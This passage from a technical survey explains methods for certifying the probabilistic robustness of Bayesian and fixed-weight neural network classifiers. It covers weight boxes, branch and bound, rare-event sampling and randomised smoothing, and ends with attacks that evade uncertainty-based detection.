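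Interval propagation carries a lowest and highest value through each layer. The product wx lies between 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, and the ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. Multiplying by v gives a range from 0.512 to 1.728, and subtracting 0.5 gives 0.012 to 1.228. The output is always positive, so every network in the box is safe. The box has probability 0.9545², so at least 91.1% of drawn networks are safe. The true figure is 99.8%. A single larger box of the same shape can't improve the bound much, because the lowest output is negative at 2.1 standard deviations.

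With negative numbers, any of the four combinations of endpoints may give the lowest product, so the method checks all four. Otherwise the calculation is the same for every layer of a large network.

When boxes around different draws overlap, adding their probabilities counts some networks twice. Because two overlapping boxes intersect in another box, Wicker and colleagues can correct for this by subtracting the probability of each pairwise intersection from the sum. The result never exceeds the probability of the union.

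In 2023 they added an upper bound on probabilistic safety, computed from boxes of unsafe networks. To show that a box is unsafe, the verifier needs only one input in T at which every network in the box gives an unacceptable output. It finds a candidate with a standard attack on the network at the centre of the box, then propagates the box of weights with the input fixed at that point.

### Linear propagation

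Interval propagation does not account for different parts of a network receiving the same input. Suppose two hidden units compute w₁x and w₂x, with w₁ between 1.9 and 2.1, w₂ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x between 0.8 and 1.2, and the output is w₁x − w₂x. The lowest value of w₁x is 1.52 and the highest value of w₂x is 1.32, so interval propagation gives a lower bound of 0.20. The output cannot actually be that low, because w₁x is 1.52 only when x = 0.8 and w₂x is 1.32 only when x = 1.2.

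Linear propagation keeps x and the weights as variables. It encloses each activation function between two lines, as verifiers already do for fixed networks. The new difficulty is that products such as w₁x now contain two variables. McCormick's inequalities, used earlier for products of kernels, replace them with linear expressions:

w₁x ≥ 1.9x + 0.8w₁ − 1.52,

w₂x ≤ 1.1x + 0.8w₂ − 0.88.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

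w₁x − w₂x ≥ 0.8x + 0.8w₁ − 0.8w₂ − 0.64.

The right-hand side is lowest at x = 0.8, w₁ = 1.9 and w₂ = 1.1, where it equals 0.64. This is the true minimum, and more than three times the interval bound. But in the one-unit network above, linear propagation would give the same lower bound as interval propagation, 0.012, because every term is lowest at the same corner. It is also slower, since its running time grows with the square of the number of layers, while that of interval propagation grows in proportion to the number of layers.

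### From boxes to the averaged decision

The same boxes can bound the class probability that a BNN gives after averaging. For each box, the verifier finds the lowest probability that any network in it gives the chosen class anywhere in T. The lower bound is then

(probability of box 1) × (its lowest class probability) + (probability of box 2) × (its lowest class probability) + …

For the lower bound, the verifier assumes that networks outside all the boxes give the class a probability of zero. For the upper bound, it uses the highest probability in each box and assumes that the remaining networks give the class a probability of one. The boxes don't need to be safe here, but they must not overlap.

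In the one-unit network with a logistic link, the lowest output in the box is 0.012, which corresponds to a class probability of 0.503. Multiplying by 0.911 gives a lower bound of 0.458 on the averaged class probability. Because this is below 0.5, it doesn't certify the averaged decision, even though at least 91% of drawn networks are safe. The bound is low because it treats every network in the box as if it were the worst one.

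Cutting the box into smaller ones tightens the lower bound. If we divide each weight's range into four pieces, each a standard deviation wide, we get 16 boxes and a lower bound of 0.506, which is just enough. The true minimum is 0.574. This is easy with two weights, but cutting the range of each of 1,000 weights in half would produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ boxes.

### How much probability a box holds

The number of weights also limits the first step of the method. A box that extends three standard deviations on each side of the mean contains 99.73% of the probability for one weight, 76% for 100 independent weights, 7% for 1,000, and about two parts in a trillion for 10,000.

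Using more boxes of the same size doesn't solve this. Wicker and colleagues write that the number of boxes must grow with the square of the number of hidden units. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, say it grows exponentially with the number of weights. The arithmetic supports the second claim. To cover 90% of the probability with boxes of three standard deviations, a verifier needs at least 14 boxes for 1,000 weights and about 500 billion for 10,000, even if none overlap.

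The box needed to hold a given probability widens slowly as the number of weights grows. A single box centred on the mean holds 90% of the probability if it extends 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 weights, or 4.9 for 100,000. A box centred on a random draw has to be about 1.4 times as wide. The propagation step then gives loose bounds, because it assumes that all the weights can take their worst values together. If a hidden unit adds up 100 inputs equal to one, each multiplied by its own weight, the sum is typically about 10 standard deviations of a single weight away from its mean. In a box of 3.9 standard deviations, the worst case is 390, and the bounds on later layers have to cover that whole range.

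Some posteriors avoid this problem. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, for example, represents the posterior by a finite list of sampled networks. If the deployed system averages over that list, each box can shrink to a single point and the boxes still cover the whole deployed model. The verifier can then check the networks one by one with tools for fixed weights.

### Searching for larger boxes

Batten and colleagues adapt the size and shape of each box to the image. Their first algorithm, Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE), starts with a small box, enlarges it by equal steps in every direction until the safety check fails, and keeps the last box that passed. The user no longer has to guess a width that suits every input.

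The second algorithm, Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE), also uses the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. If raising a weight makes the output safer, the box extends further upwards than downwards in that weight. If the gradient is zero, as it is for weights feeding a ReLU that is switched off, the box extends further both ways. In the one-unit network, raising either weight raises the output. Extending the box to three standard deviations above the mean while leaving it at two below therefore increases the certified probability from 91.1% to 95.2% without changing the lowest output.

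They compared both algorithms with fixed-size boxes, giving every method the same number of propagation runs per image. The table gives the average certified safety for some of their networks. "2 × 50" means two hidden layers of 50 units.

| Dataset and network | Change allowed per pixel | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| MNIST, 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
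| MNIST, 2 × 50 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| MNIST, 2 × 150 | 0.001 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| MNIST, 2 × 1024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

The largest gain in these results is 32.4 percentage points, on the first network, although the abstract describes the bounds as up to 40% tighter. For one CIFAR-10 image, using the gradient raised the certified probability from 36.5% to 97.8%. Computing the gradients added at most 3.3% to the running time.

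They also claim to prove that PIE and GIE never do worse than fixed boxes around the same draws. This is true of PIE, because its first box is the fixed one. GIE starts with a larger box, which may fail the check when the fixed one would pass, so the proof doesn't hold for GIE. In the experiments, GIE was never worse.

The results also depend on how little the weights vary. In most of the MNIST networks, which came from the 2020 study, the weights have standard deviations of around 0.00001. A 1 × 128 network has about 100,000 weights, so a box holding 90% of the probability has to extend 4.9 standard deviations, or about 0.00005 per weight. For an image whose pixel values add up to 100, changing the weights by that much moves a hidden unit by at most 0.005, so these networks are close to having fixed weights. Batten and colleagues trained the 2 × 50 and 2 × 150 networks to have standard deviations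 of around 0.001, which makes the same shift a hundred times larger. The CIFAR-10 row is also easier than it looks, because only the last three layers have uncertain weights and the allowed change is printed as zero, which would mean that the attacker does nothing.

For most of the networks, a gap remains between the certified probability and an estimate from 50 sampled networks per image. The estimate counts the sampled networks that interval propagation could prove safe individually.

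### An error in the earlier figures

While running the comparison, Batten and colleagues found a mistake in the code behind the 2020 paper, and they corrected it before producing the figures above. The code took each weight separately, computed the probability that it fell in any of the boxes' intervals, and multiplied the results across weights. It should have computed the probability of each box and then combined the boxes. The mistake counted combinations that no box contains, such as the first weight from one box with the second from another. With five boxes and 1,000 weights, the code could treat up to 5¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations as safe after checking five. Two machine-learning experts independently found the same error without being told that the code might contain one.

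Wicker and colleagues reported computing useful bounds for networks with millions of weights in a few minutes. The method is sound, but their code produced probabilities that were too high.

Some results in the 2023 paper look doubtful for a related reason. Wicker and colleagues divided the inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance system into 1.8 million regions and reported that 74% of them were safe with probability above 0.98. They used five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations. In a network with 1,000 weights, five such boxes hold at most 0.002% of the probability, and they say these networks have about 5,000. By their own formula, these settings can't give a lower bound close to 0.98. The same objection applies to their MNIST results for Gaussian posteriors, which also used five boxes of that width, on a network with about 100,000 weights. It doesn't apply to posteriors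 made of sampled networks, where the boxes are single points.

The running times are still informative, since checking a box takes the same time whatever its probability.

| Task | Network | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, Gaussian posterior | 1 × 125 | 0.54 seconds |
| Collision avoidance, sampled posterior | 1 × 125 | 0.07 seconds |
| Strength of concrete | 1 × 100 | 1.7 seconds |
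| Power plant output | 1 × 100 | 1.5 seconds |
| MNIST | 1 × 128 | 24.8 seconds on one processor core |
| Two types of traffic sign | Convolutional, 471,000 weights | 34.2 seconds |

### Averaging one layer at a time

Weight boxes are an indirect way to certify an averaged decision, because the average doesn't depend on finding a region of safe networks. *BNN-DP* (2023) uses a dynamic program, a calculation that works backwards through a sequence of stages, which here are the network's layers. It bounds the values passing between layers and integrates over the weights, so it doesn't need a box that contains most of the probability in weight space.

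The one-unit network shows why this helps. Let z be the output of the hidden unit, and average the class probability over v alone:

V(z) = average over v of logistic(vz − 0.5).

V is a function of one variable, z. For inputs in T and values of w within five standard deviations of the mean, z lies between 0.4 and 1.8. V rises from 0.475 to 0.784 over that range, and the straight line joining those two points stays below it. The line is easy to average over w because the average of wx is x. At x = 0.8, the worst input, the result is 0.563. This single line gives a bound much closer to the true value of 0.574 than the 0.506 obtained with 16 weight boxes. Values of w beyond five standard deviations are so rare that they change the bound by less than one in a million.

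This order of averaging assumes that weights in different layers are independent. Wicker and colleagues point out that it also can't give probabilistic safety. Under probabilistic safety, the attacker can choose a different input for each network drawn, and averaging over the weights at a fixed input removes that choice.

*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) also divides the network into layers. An ordinary Lagrangian method drops the requirement that one layer's output equal the next layer's input and adds a linear penalty for differences between them. Berrada and colleagues replace this penalty with a more general function, called a functional multiplier. The verifier can then solve each layer separately, and any choice of multipliers gives a sound bound. As Batten and colleagues explain, the best multipliers make the bound exact but may be impractical to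 find, so the verifier searches within a simpler family. In the one-unit network, the best multiplier for the hidden unit is V, so the two methods approximate the same function.

The functional Lagrangian requires weights with a finite range, which excludes Gaussian posteriors. A user could cut off the tails of a Gaussian posterior, but with 1,000 weights, cutting at three standard deviations removes 93% of the networks drawn from the original posterior. Cutting at five removes about 0.06%, so no class probability can change by more than 0.0006.

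The 2019 sampling approach of Cardelli and colleagues is simpler than any of these methods, and the number of networks it draws doesn't depend on the number of weights. If each check took a second, the 26,492 draws in the earlier example would take over seven hours for one test input. Draws that the checker can't decide should count as unsafe, so that the estimate is conservative.

| Method | Property | Guarantee | Posterior | Main limitation |
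|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight boxes | Probabilistic safety and decision robustness | Certain | Gaussian or a finite list of networks | Large boxes give loose output bounds, and small ones hold little probability |
| Functional Lagrangian | Decision robustness | Certain | Weights with a finite range | The best multipliers may be impractical to find |
| *BNN-DP* | Decision robustness | Certain | Independent layers | Each layer adds approximation error |
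| Sampling | Probabilistic safety | Statistical | Any that can be sampled | Thousands of network checks per test input |

Layer-by-layer methods seem the natural first choice for a system that averages its networks' predictions. If the system instead runs a single network drawn from the posterior, sampling works far better on large models than weight boxes, which are worth using only when the user can't accept a statistical guarantee.

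### Results published in 2025

In the new experiments that Wicker and colleagues added to the 2025 version of their paper, training made the largest difference. On MNIST, they compared ordinary training with a robust version that also scores networks on their worst outputs under small input changes. For a network with 100 hidden units, they obtained only low bounds on probabilistic safety after ordinary training, even when each pixel could change by just 0.001. Robust training gave useful bounds for changes of up to 0.1.

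Adding layers lowered the bounds more than adding width did. With ordinary training, the bounds were above 0.7 for networks of every width with one hidden layer, but fell in deeper ones. With robust training and an input change of 0.03, they began to fall only in wide networks with three layers.

For pneumonia detection on chest X-rays, the method gave non-trivial bounds on the averaged prediction of a four-layer convolutional network for images of up to 128 by 128 pixels. Such images have 16,384 inputs, many more than the GP methods in earlier sections can handle. At 224 by 224 pixels the bounds were useless. A non-trivial bound only has to be above zero, so it does not by itself certify a two-class decision, which requires a bound above one half.

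Robust training can greatly reduce accuracy. In the 2023 experiments with two types of traffic sign, ordinary training reached 98% accuracy, but the method couldn't certify any images. With robust training, it certified a reported 53.8% of 250 images against changes of 2/255 per pixel value, but accuracy fell to 72%. The 2025 network distinguishes three types of sign with 96% accuracy, and the method gives non-trivial bounds for changes of up to 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

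## Certifying a network with fixed weights by probability

Most deployed networks have a single set of weights, so they have no posterior to supply a probability. The randomness can instead come from the input, as with sensor noise, or from noise that the system adds before it classifies. A certificate for random inputs bounds how often noise changes the decision, but it doesn't cover an attacker who picks the input. Noise added by the system can guarantee the decision against every small change to the input.

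### Computing the probability

BaB-prob, the method of Wang and Tsiotras, checks whether the output of a ReLU network is positive with at least a required probability η. In a classifier, the output is the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. When every ReLU is determined to be on or off, the network is a linear function of its input, and probabilities are much easier to compute. Otherwise, BaB-prob encloses each undetermined ReLU between two lines, which gives one linear function below the network's output and another above it. The probability that the lower function is positive is a sound lower bound on the probability that the output is positive. An earlier method, PROVEN, stops at this bound, while BaB-prob goes on to split the problem.

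Take f(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x), with x uniform between −1 and 1. The output is positive when x is below 0.5, so the true probability is 0.75. The chord above the ReLU is (x + 1)/2, so f is at least −x/2, which is positive for half of the inputs. This gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the probability. The line below the ReLU is zero, so f is at most 0.5, which gives an upper bound of 1. If η is 0.7, these bounds don't show whether the probability is at least η. BaB-prob then splits on whether the ReLU is on. When it is on, f = 0.5 − x, and inputs between 0 and 0.5 contribute 0.25. When it is off, f is always 0.5, and the negative inputs contribute 0.5. The total is exactly 0.75.

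In deeper layers, a ReLU's input is not a linear function of x, so a condition such as "this ReLU is on" has no exact linear form. BaB-prob therefore counts only inputs that certainly satisfy all of a branch's conditions in the lower bound, and all inputs that might satisfy them in the upper bound. One version avoids this problem by splitting ReLUs in order from the first layer, so that everything before the next ReLU to be split is already linear. A second version first splits the ReLUs expected to tighten the bounds most. Both versions eventually finish because a network has finitely many ReLUs, but 100 undecided ReLUs could require 2¹⁰⁰ branches.

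The main alternative divides the input space, as Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) do in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. Wang and Tsiotras compared the methods with η = 0.95 and a two-minute limit per problem. The last two rows come from the 2025 benchmarks of VNN-COMP, a competition for network verifiers.

| Problem | Inputs | Decided by PROVEN | Decided by input splitting | Decided by the better version of BaB-prob |
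|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 256 units | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| Text classification (safenlp) | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |

Splitting ReLUs works much better for images, and splitting inputs works better for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. The noise in the image problems is very weak. For MNIST, the noise stays within a ball of radius 0.02 with probability 99.7%. If the ball is Euclidean and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation per pixel is about 0.0007, or a sixth of a grey level. Each problem also compares the correct class with only one other class, chosen at random.

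The reported certificates are also statistical, because a branch with many conditions requires a high-dimensional Gaussian integral, which the program estimates from 100,000 samples. Wang and Tsiotras calculate a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems they verified. But their formula assumes one test on a fixed set of branches, whereas the program tests repeatedly until the confidence is high enough or time runs out, so the true confidence may be lower.

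*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) improves on plain input splitting for networks with few inputs. The method samples the network to find roughly where safe inputs become unsafe, then fits a regression tree that splits the input space along that boundary. A standard verifier checks each resulting box. The safe boxes bound the probability of safety from below and the unsafe boxes bound it from above, as boxes of weights do for a BNN.

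On one ACAS Xu network, this method took 47 seconds to show that the probability of safety was at least 0.985. Plain input splitting hadn't finished after two hours. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap between the two bounds was between 0.08 and 0.65. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method still scales badly with dimension in the worst case. The ACAS Xu result also allows a failure rate of up to 1.5%, which is far too high when the goal is to rule out one failure in a million.

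### Why exact counting is hard

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) studied how many inputs on a finite grid violate a safety property. Dividing this number by the size of the grid gives the probability of a violation when every grid point is equally likely. They proved that the counting problem is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. It is at least as hard as finding one violation, since a count also shows whether there are any. The proof encodes a formula as a network so that each solution corresponds to exactly one unsafe input.

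Their exact algorithm uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains any unsafe input, and then whether it contains any safe one. If it contains both, the algorithm halves the region and repeats the checks on each half. For a small network with two inputs on a grid with spacing 0.01, it found 8,951 unsafe points out of 10,201, a violation rate of 87.7%. The algorithm soon becomes impractical for larger networks.

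Marzari and colleagues therefore also offer a randomised version. It repeatedly halves the region and keeps one half at random, then counts the unsafe inputs exactly in the small region that remains and scales the count up to the full region. This gives a lower bound on the violation rate with a stated confidence. A safety claim needs an upper bound, which a user could get by counting the safe inputs instead.

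The hardness result applies to exact counts in the worst case. Sampling can still estimate a probability to within one percentage point in any number of dimensions, but that precision isn't enough when the failure probability is far below one percent.

### The rule of three

Suppose noise changes the decision with probability p, and a verifier runs n independent trials. The probability that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, a clean run would be surprising, so after a clean run the verifier can reject that value of p. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

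p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A run of n trials with no failures therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. The 95% means that if the true rate is above 3/n, such a run happens less than 5% of the time. The verifier must fix n in advance, because restarting after each failure would eventually produce a run with no failures for almost any classifier.

If a safety case requires a failure rate of at most one in a billion, the verifier needs about three billion trials without a failure. At 10,000 classifications a second, that takes three and a half days for a single test image. A classifier whose true failure rate is exactly one in a billion would fail this test 95% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its true rate has to be about 28 times lower than the required rate.

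Estimating the failure rate p takes even more trials than bounding it. With n trials, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires n = 100/p, or a hundred billion trials for a failure rate of one in a billion. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same figure, 10^(r+2) samples for a failure probability near 10^(−r).

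### Rare-event methods

Multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues applied to neural networks, replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. It gives each noisy input a score, such as the network's highest output for any wrong class minus its output for the correct class. The decision fails when this score reaches zero. The method sets rising levels that end at zero and estimates the probability of reaching each level given that the previous one has been reached. The product of these probabilities estimates the failure probability.

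If each step has probability 0.1, nine steps reach a probability of one in a billion. With 1,000 independent samples at each level, or 9,000 in total, the relative error is about 28%. Simple sampling would need about 12 billion samples for the same accuracy. To generate samples at the higher levels, the method copies those that reached the current level and makes many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes it back below the level. The real saving is therefore smaller, because each change requires another run of the network. In engineering, the same idea is called subset simulation, and *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) lists it among the standard ways to reduce the number of samples.

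These methods rely on the score rising gradually on the way to a failure and on the random steps reaching every region where failures occur. Suppose one group of failures has probability 10⁻⁹ and the score rises gradually towards it, while another has probability 10⁻⁶ but is in a small region surrounded by inputs that score as safe as ordinary ones. The first 1,000 samples have about one chance in a thousand of hitting the second region, and small steps are unlikely to find it later. The method would then report about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times too low, and repeated runs would probably give similar estimates. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) describes degenerate behaviour of existing methods on several problems with more than one failure region, and proposes a method that searches for the regions separately.

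Importance sampling has a similar weakness. It draws inputs from a distribution that produces more failures, then weights each one by how likely it was under the original distribution. If inputs from a failure region are rare under the new distribution, the estimate will usually miss that region. Zhao also lists newer estimators that use the network's gradients to move towards failures more efficiently, but gradients don't help where the score is flat. The 3/n bound requires only independent draws from the right distribution, so it is the safer basis for a certificate whenever the verifier can run enough trials.

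### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to certify against the worst case. It replaces the classifier with one that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy with the original network and returns the most common class. Zhao points out that the method aims to certify a distance within which no adversarial example exists, so it does not measure probabilistic robustness even though it uses random perturbations.

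Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the network assigns noisy copies of x to class A with probability at least p > 1/2. If an attacker adds a change δ to x, the centre of the noise moves by δ. We want to know how far this shift can lower the probability of A.

The answer depends on which inputs the network assigns to A. When the centre moves, the ratio of the new density to the old one rises steadily in the direction of δ. The worst case for A is therefore a half-space containing all the inputs on the side away from δ, up to a flat boundary placed so that they have probability p before the attack. Replacing any part of this half-space with a part of the other side that has the same original probability would exchange low-ratio inputs for higher-ratio ones, so the probability of A after the attack could only increase.

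The half-space reaches a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of δ. After the attack, the centre of the noise is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, the Euclidean length of δ. The probability of A is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above one half whenever

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

This is the certified radius. The proof makes no assumption about the network, so it works for any architecture and any number of layers.

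For example, take σ = 0.25 and 1,000 noisy copies of a 28 by 28 image with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the network classifies 900 of them as A, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a lower bound of 0.861 on p with 95% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.861) is 1.09, the certified radius is 0.27. An attacker could change one pixel by 0.27, or every pixel by just under 0.01 (about two and a half grey levels), without changing the smoothed decision. Reducing the chance of a false certificate from 5% to one in a million lowers the radius only to 0.23.

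Once the vote is nearly unanimous, adding samples increases the certified radius only slowly. If all 1,000 copies vote for A, the 3/n rule gives p ≥ 0.997 and a radius of 0.69. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is only 1.00. Increasing σ would also enlarge the radius if the votes stayed the same, but they usually change because the network has to recognise noisier images. Noise with σ = 0.25 already moves this image by a distance of about 7, or 26 times the certified radius in the example.

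Sampling estimates only the probability of A at the original input, and the proof extends this to a worst-case guarantee for every δ within the radius. The proof works because an attacker can move the centre of the noise but can't control the individual draws, and moving a Gaussian a short distance changes the probability of any event only slightly. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still have an adversarial example extremely close to x.

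The proof concerns exact probabilities, but a deployed system must estimate them by voting. Near the edge of the certified radius, the probability of A may be barely above one half, and A could easily lose a vote of 1,000 copies. A user can leave a margin by requiring A to have a probability of at least 0.6 after the attack. In the example, this reduces the radius from 0.27 to 0.21, and the chance that A fails to win a majority of the 1,000 votes is then at most about two in a billion. The system must also draw fresh noise after it receives the input. If it reuses the same 1,000 noise patterns, an attacker who knows them can search for an input that defeats them.

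### Training for noise and training for attacks

Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models across seven datasets and ten architectures, including the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier, which had no resistance to attacks. Noise training gave almost no resistance to strong attacks on the other datasets either. One training method, which emphasises the worst of several random perturbations, gave 33% accuracy under a common gradient attack but 0% under two stronger attacks.

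Adversarial training helped against random noise as well as attacks. On CIFAR-10, all six adversarial training methods in the main comparison kept the correct class for more than 99% of random perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel value. They also did better than training with random noise when the noise at test time was larger than in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods for random noise.

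That conclusion depends partly on how they score robustness to noise. The attack score includes all images, but the noise score includes only those the network classified correctly without noise, so it doesn't reflect the accuracy that adversarial training loses on clean images. Multiplying each noise score by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that a network classifies correctly both before and after noise.

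| Largest change per pixel value | Noise training, published score | Adversarial training, published score | Noise training, all images | Adversarial training, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99.1% | 99.6% | 93.3% | 83.5% |
| 0.08 | 90.9% | 97.9% | 85.6% | 82.1% |
| 0.10 | 82.3% | 96.6% | 77.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.12 | 70.5% | 94.9% | 66.4% | 79.5% |

For small noise and no attacker, the noise-trained network is clearly the better choice. Adversarial training becomes better somewhere between 0.08 and 0.10. (The published differences between training and test scores must use another definition, because adding the 11.4 points reported for this adversarially trained network to its test score of 99.6% would give more than 100%.)

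Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) try to combine the two kinds of training in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. They generate adversarial examples but give less weight to those with the highest loss. With their scaling constant set to 1, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. They report consistent improvements in probabilistic robustness.

Their justification is a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, stated in terms of Kullback–Leibler divergence. Most of its terms cancel, which leaves

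failure probability ≤ (average loss under noise)/(lowest loss at any misclassified input).

A misclassified input gives its correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. By Markov's inequality, an average loss of 0.01 under noise therefore limits the failure rate to 1.4%. But ordinary noise training already minimises this average loss. The new method samples adversarial examples more often, but the weights it applies to the samples exactly cancel this, so with enough samples the two methods have the same objective. Any advantage over noise training must come from using few samples, or approximate ones, at each step.

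### When the noise distribution is unknown

All the guarantees for random inputs assume that the verifier knows the noise distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, replace this distribution with a set of possible ones and take the lowest robustness that any of them gives. The result is at least the worst-case robustness and at most the probabilistic robustness under each distribution in the set.

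Robustness then depends on which distributions the set contains. In the two-point model with γ = 1.002, uniform noise leaves the decision unchanged 99.9% of the time. If the set contains every distribution on T, it includes one that always produces −0.002, so robustness is zero. If the set contains only distributions whose density is at most twice the uniform density, robustness is still at least 99.8%.

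Wang and colleagues search for the worst distribution among mixtures of Gaussians, using a small neural network to set each mixture's parameters. In their experiments on three image datasets, this gave lower robustness estimates than the usual fixed distributions. They also prove that letting the noise depend on the image can only lower the result. However, the search may miss the worst distribution, just as an attack may miss an adversarial example, and the estimate would then be too high. The method also chooses the distribution for the damage it does to the classifier, so the result is of little use for judging robustness to a particular camera's noise unless measurements of that noise limit which distributions are searched.

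A user who can bound the error in a noise model gets a guarantee without any search. If the true density is never more than c times the assumed one, the true failure rate is at most c times the certified rate. But c can be very large for images. If the noise is independent across the pixels of a 28 by 28 image and the true density at each pixel may be up to 1% higher than assumed, c is 1.01⁷⁸⁴, or about 2,400. With a certified failure rate of one in a billion, the true rate is then only guaranteed to be below about 2.4 in a million.

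## Whether model uncertainty can stand in for a certificate

Certifying a BNN or a large GP takes a lot of computation and often covers only small changes to the input. Trusting the uncertainty that a Bayesian model already reports would take much less computation. A system could refuse to classify inputs where its uncertainty is high, or average over its posterior and rely on the averaging to cancel attacks. Neither idea has held up well against stronger attacks, though both have serious arguments behind them.

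### Rejecting uncertain inputs

A GP's posterior variance rises away from the training inputs, so checking it will detect attackers who can change the class only by moving an input away from all the training data. The check takes one evaluation of a formula, with no search over T.

In the two-point model, rejecting every input with a posterior variance above 0.15 makes it harder for an attacker to change the class. An attacker who starts at x* = 1 can change the class by moving the input just past x = 0, but the variance there is about 0.4, so the system rejects the input. The variance doesn't fall back to 0.15 until x = −0.72, so the attacker must change the input by 1.72 instead of 1. However, an attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering can do so by moving the input to 1.27.

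In label regression, the variance doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't show where the class changes. If two training inputs with opposite labels are 0.1 apart, the variance is 0.050 at each of them and 0.048 at the midpoint, where the class changes. Any variance threshold low enough to reject the midpoint would also reject both training inputs.

The variance also can't rise much over a short distance. The posterior standard deviations at two inputs differ by at most the standard deviation of f(x) − f(x′), which in the two-point model is at most the distance between the inputs. The standard deviation is 0.301 at x* and 0.387 at the rejection threshold, so the system accepts every input within 0.086 of x*, whatever class it assigns. Rejection can catch only attacks that move the input far enough relative to the kernel's lengthscale.

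### How the variance changes with data and depth

Cardelli and colleagues measured how much the variance can rise near a test image, using their MNIST models with the ReLU kernel. They took the most prominent patch in each of three images, let every pixel in it change by up to 0.15, and computed

(highest posterior variance in T)/(posterior variance at x*).

The ratio rose steadily as the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 images, which should make a variance threshold more effective. It fell quickly to a plateau as the depth of the corresponding network increased from 1 to 10 layers, which weakens the threshold. One likely reason is that the ReLU kernel makes different inputs more correlated as depth increases, so a deep model treats an altered image as more similar to the training images.

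If the kernel stays the same, extra training data never increase the variance anywhere, so altered images don't become more uncertain. The ratio rises only because the variance falls faster at x*. In the two-point model with T = [0.5, 1.5], the ratio rises from 1 before training to 3.2 afterwards, although the variance falls throughout T.

The ratio also uses the highest variance in T, while an attacker would look for the misclassified input with the lowest variance. A high ratio therefore means a threshold could catch some altered images, but those may not be the adversarial ones.

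### Attacks that keep the uncertainty low

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) describes how earlier detectors failed. In 2017, Feinman and colleagues proposed using a dropout network's uncertainty to detect adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner broke that method the same year, along with most of the other detectors of the time. In 2018, Grosse and colleagues attacked both the accuracy and the uncertainty of GP classifiers.

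Feng and colleagues built a similar attack for BNNs, called PGD+. It extends projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the direction that raises the model's loss while staying inside T. PGD+ takes 40 steps to change the class and another 40 to lower the uncertainty. The researchers then mixed equal numbers of attacked and clean images, rejected the most uncertain first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0 to 99%.

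A detector that rejects at random would score 50%. If the model classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly, the best possible score is about 85% and the worst about 15%. (The paper gives 87.5% and 12.5%, because it treats a curved graph as a straight line.)

| How the posterior was computed | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) | 60.2% | 41.3% | Not tested |
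| Dropout | 27.3% | 28.9% | 19.7% |
| Variational inference over weights | 20.3% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
| Variational inference over functions | 17.5% | 24.2% | 20.1% |

Scores below 50% mean that the system tends to reject clean images before attacked ones. Ordinary PGD, which ignores uncertainty, was enough to push every score below 50% except HMC's on MNIST. That score stayed slightly above 50% even under PGD+, so the paper's statement that every method fails is a little too strong. All the scores were above 97% when random noise of similar size replaced the attack, so uncertainty may still be useful against accidental noise.

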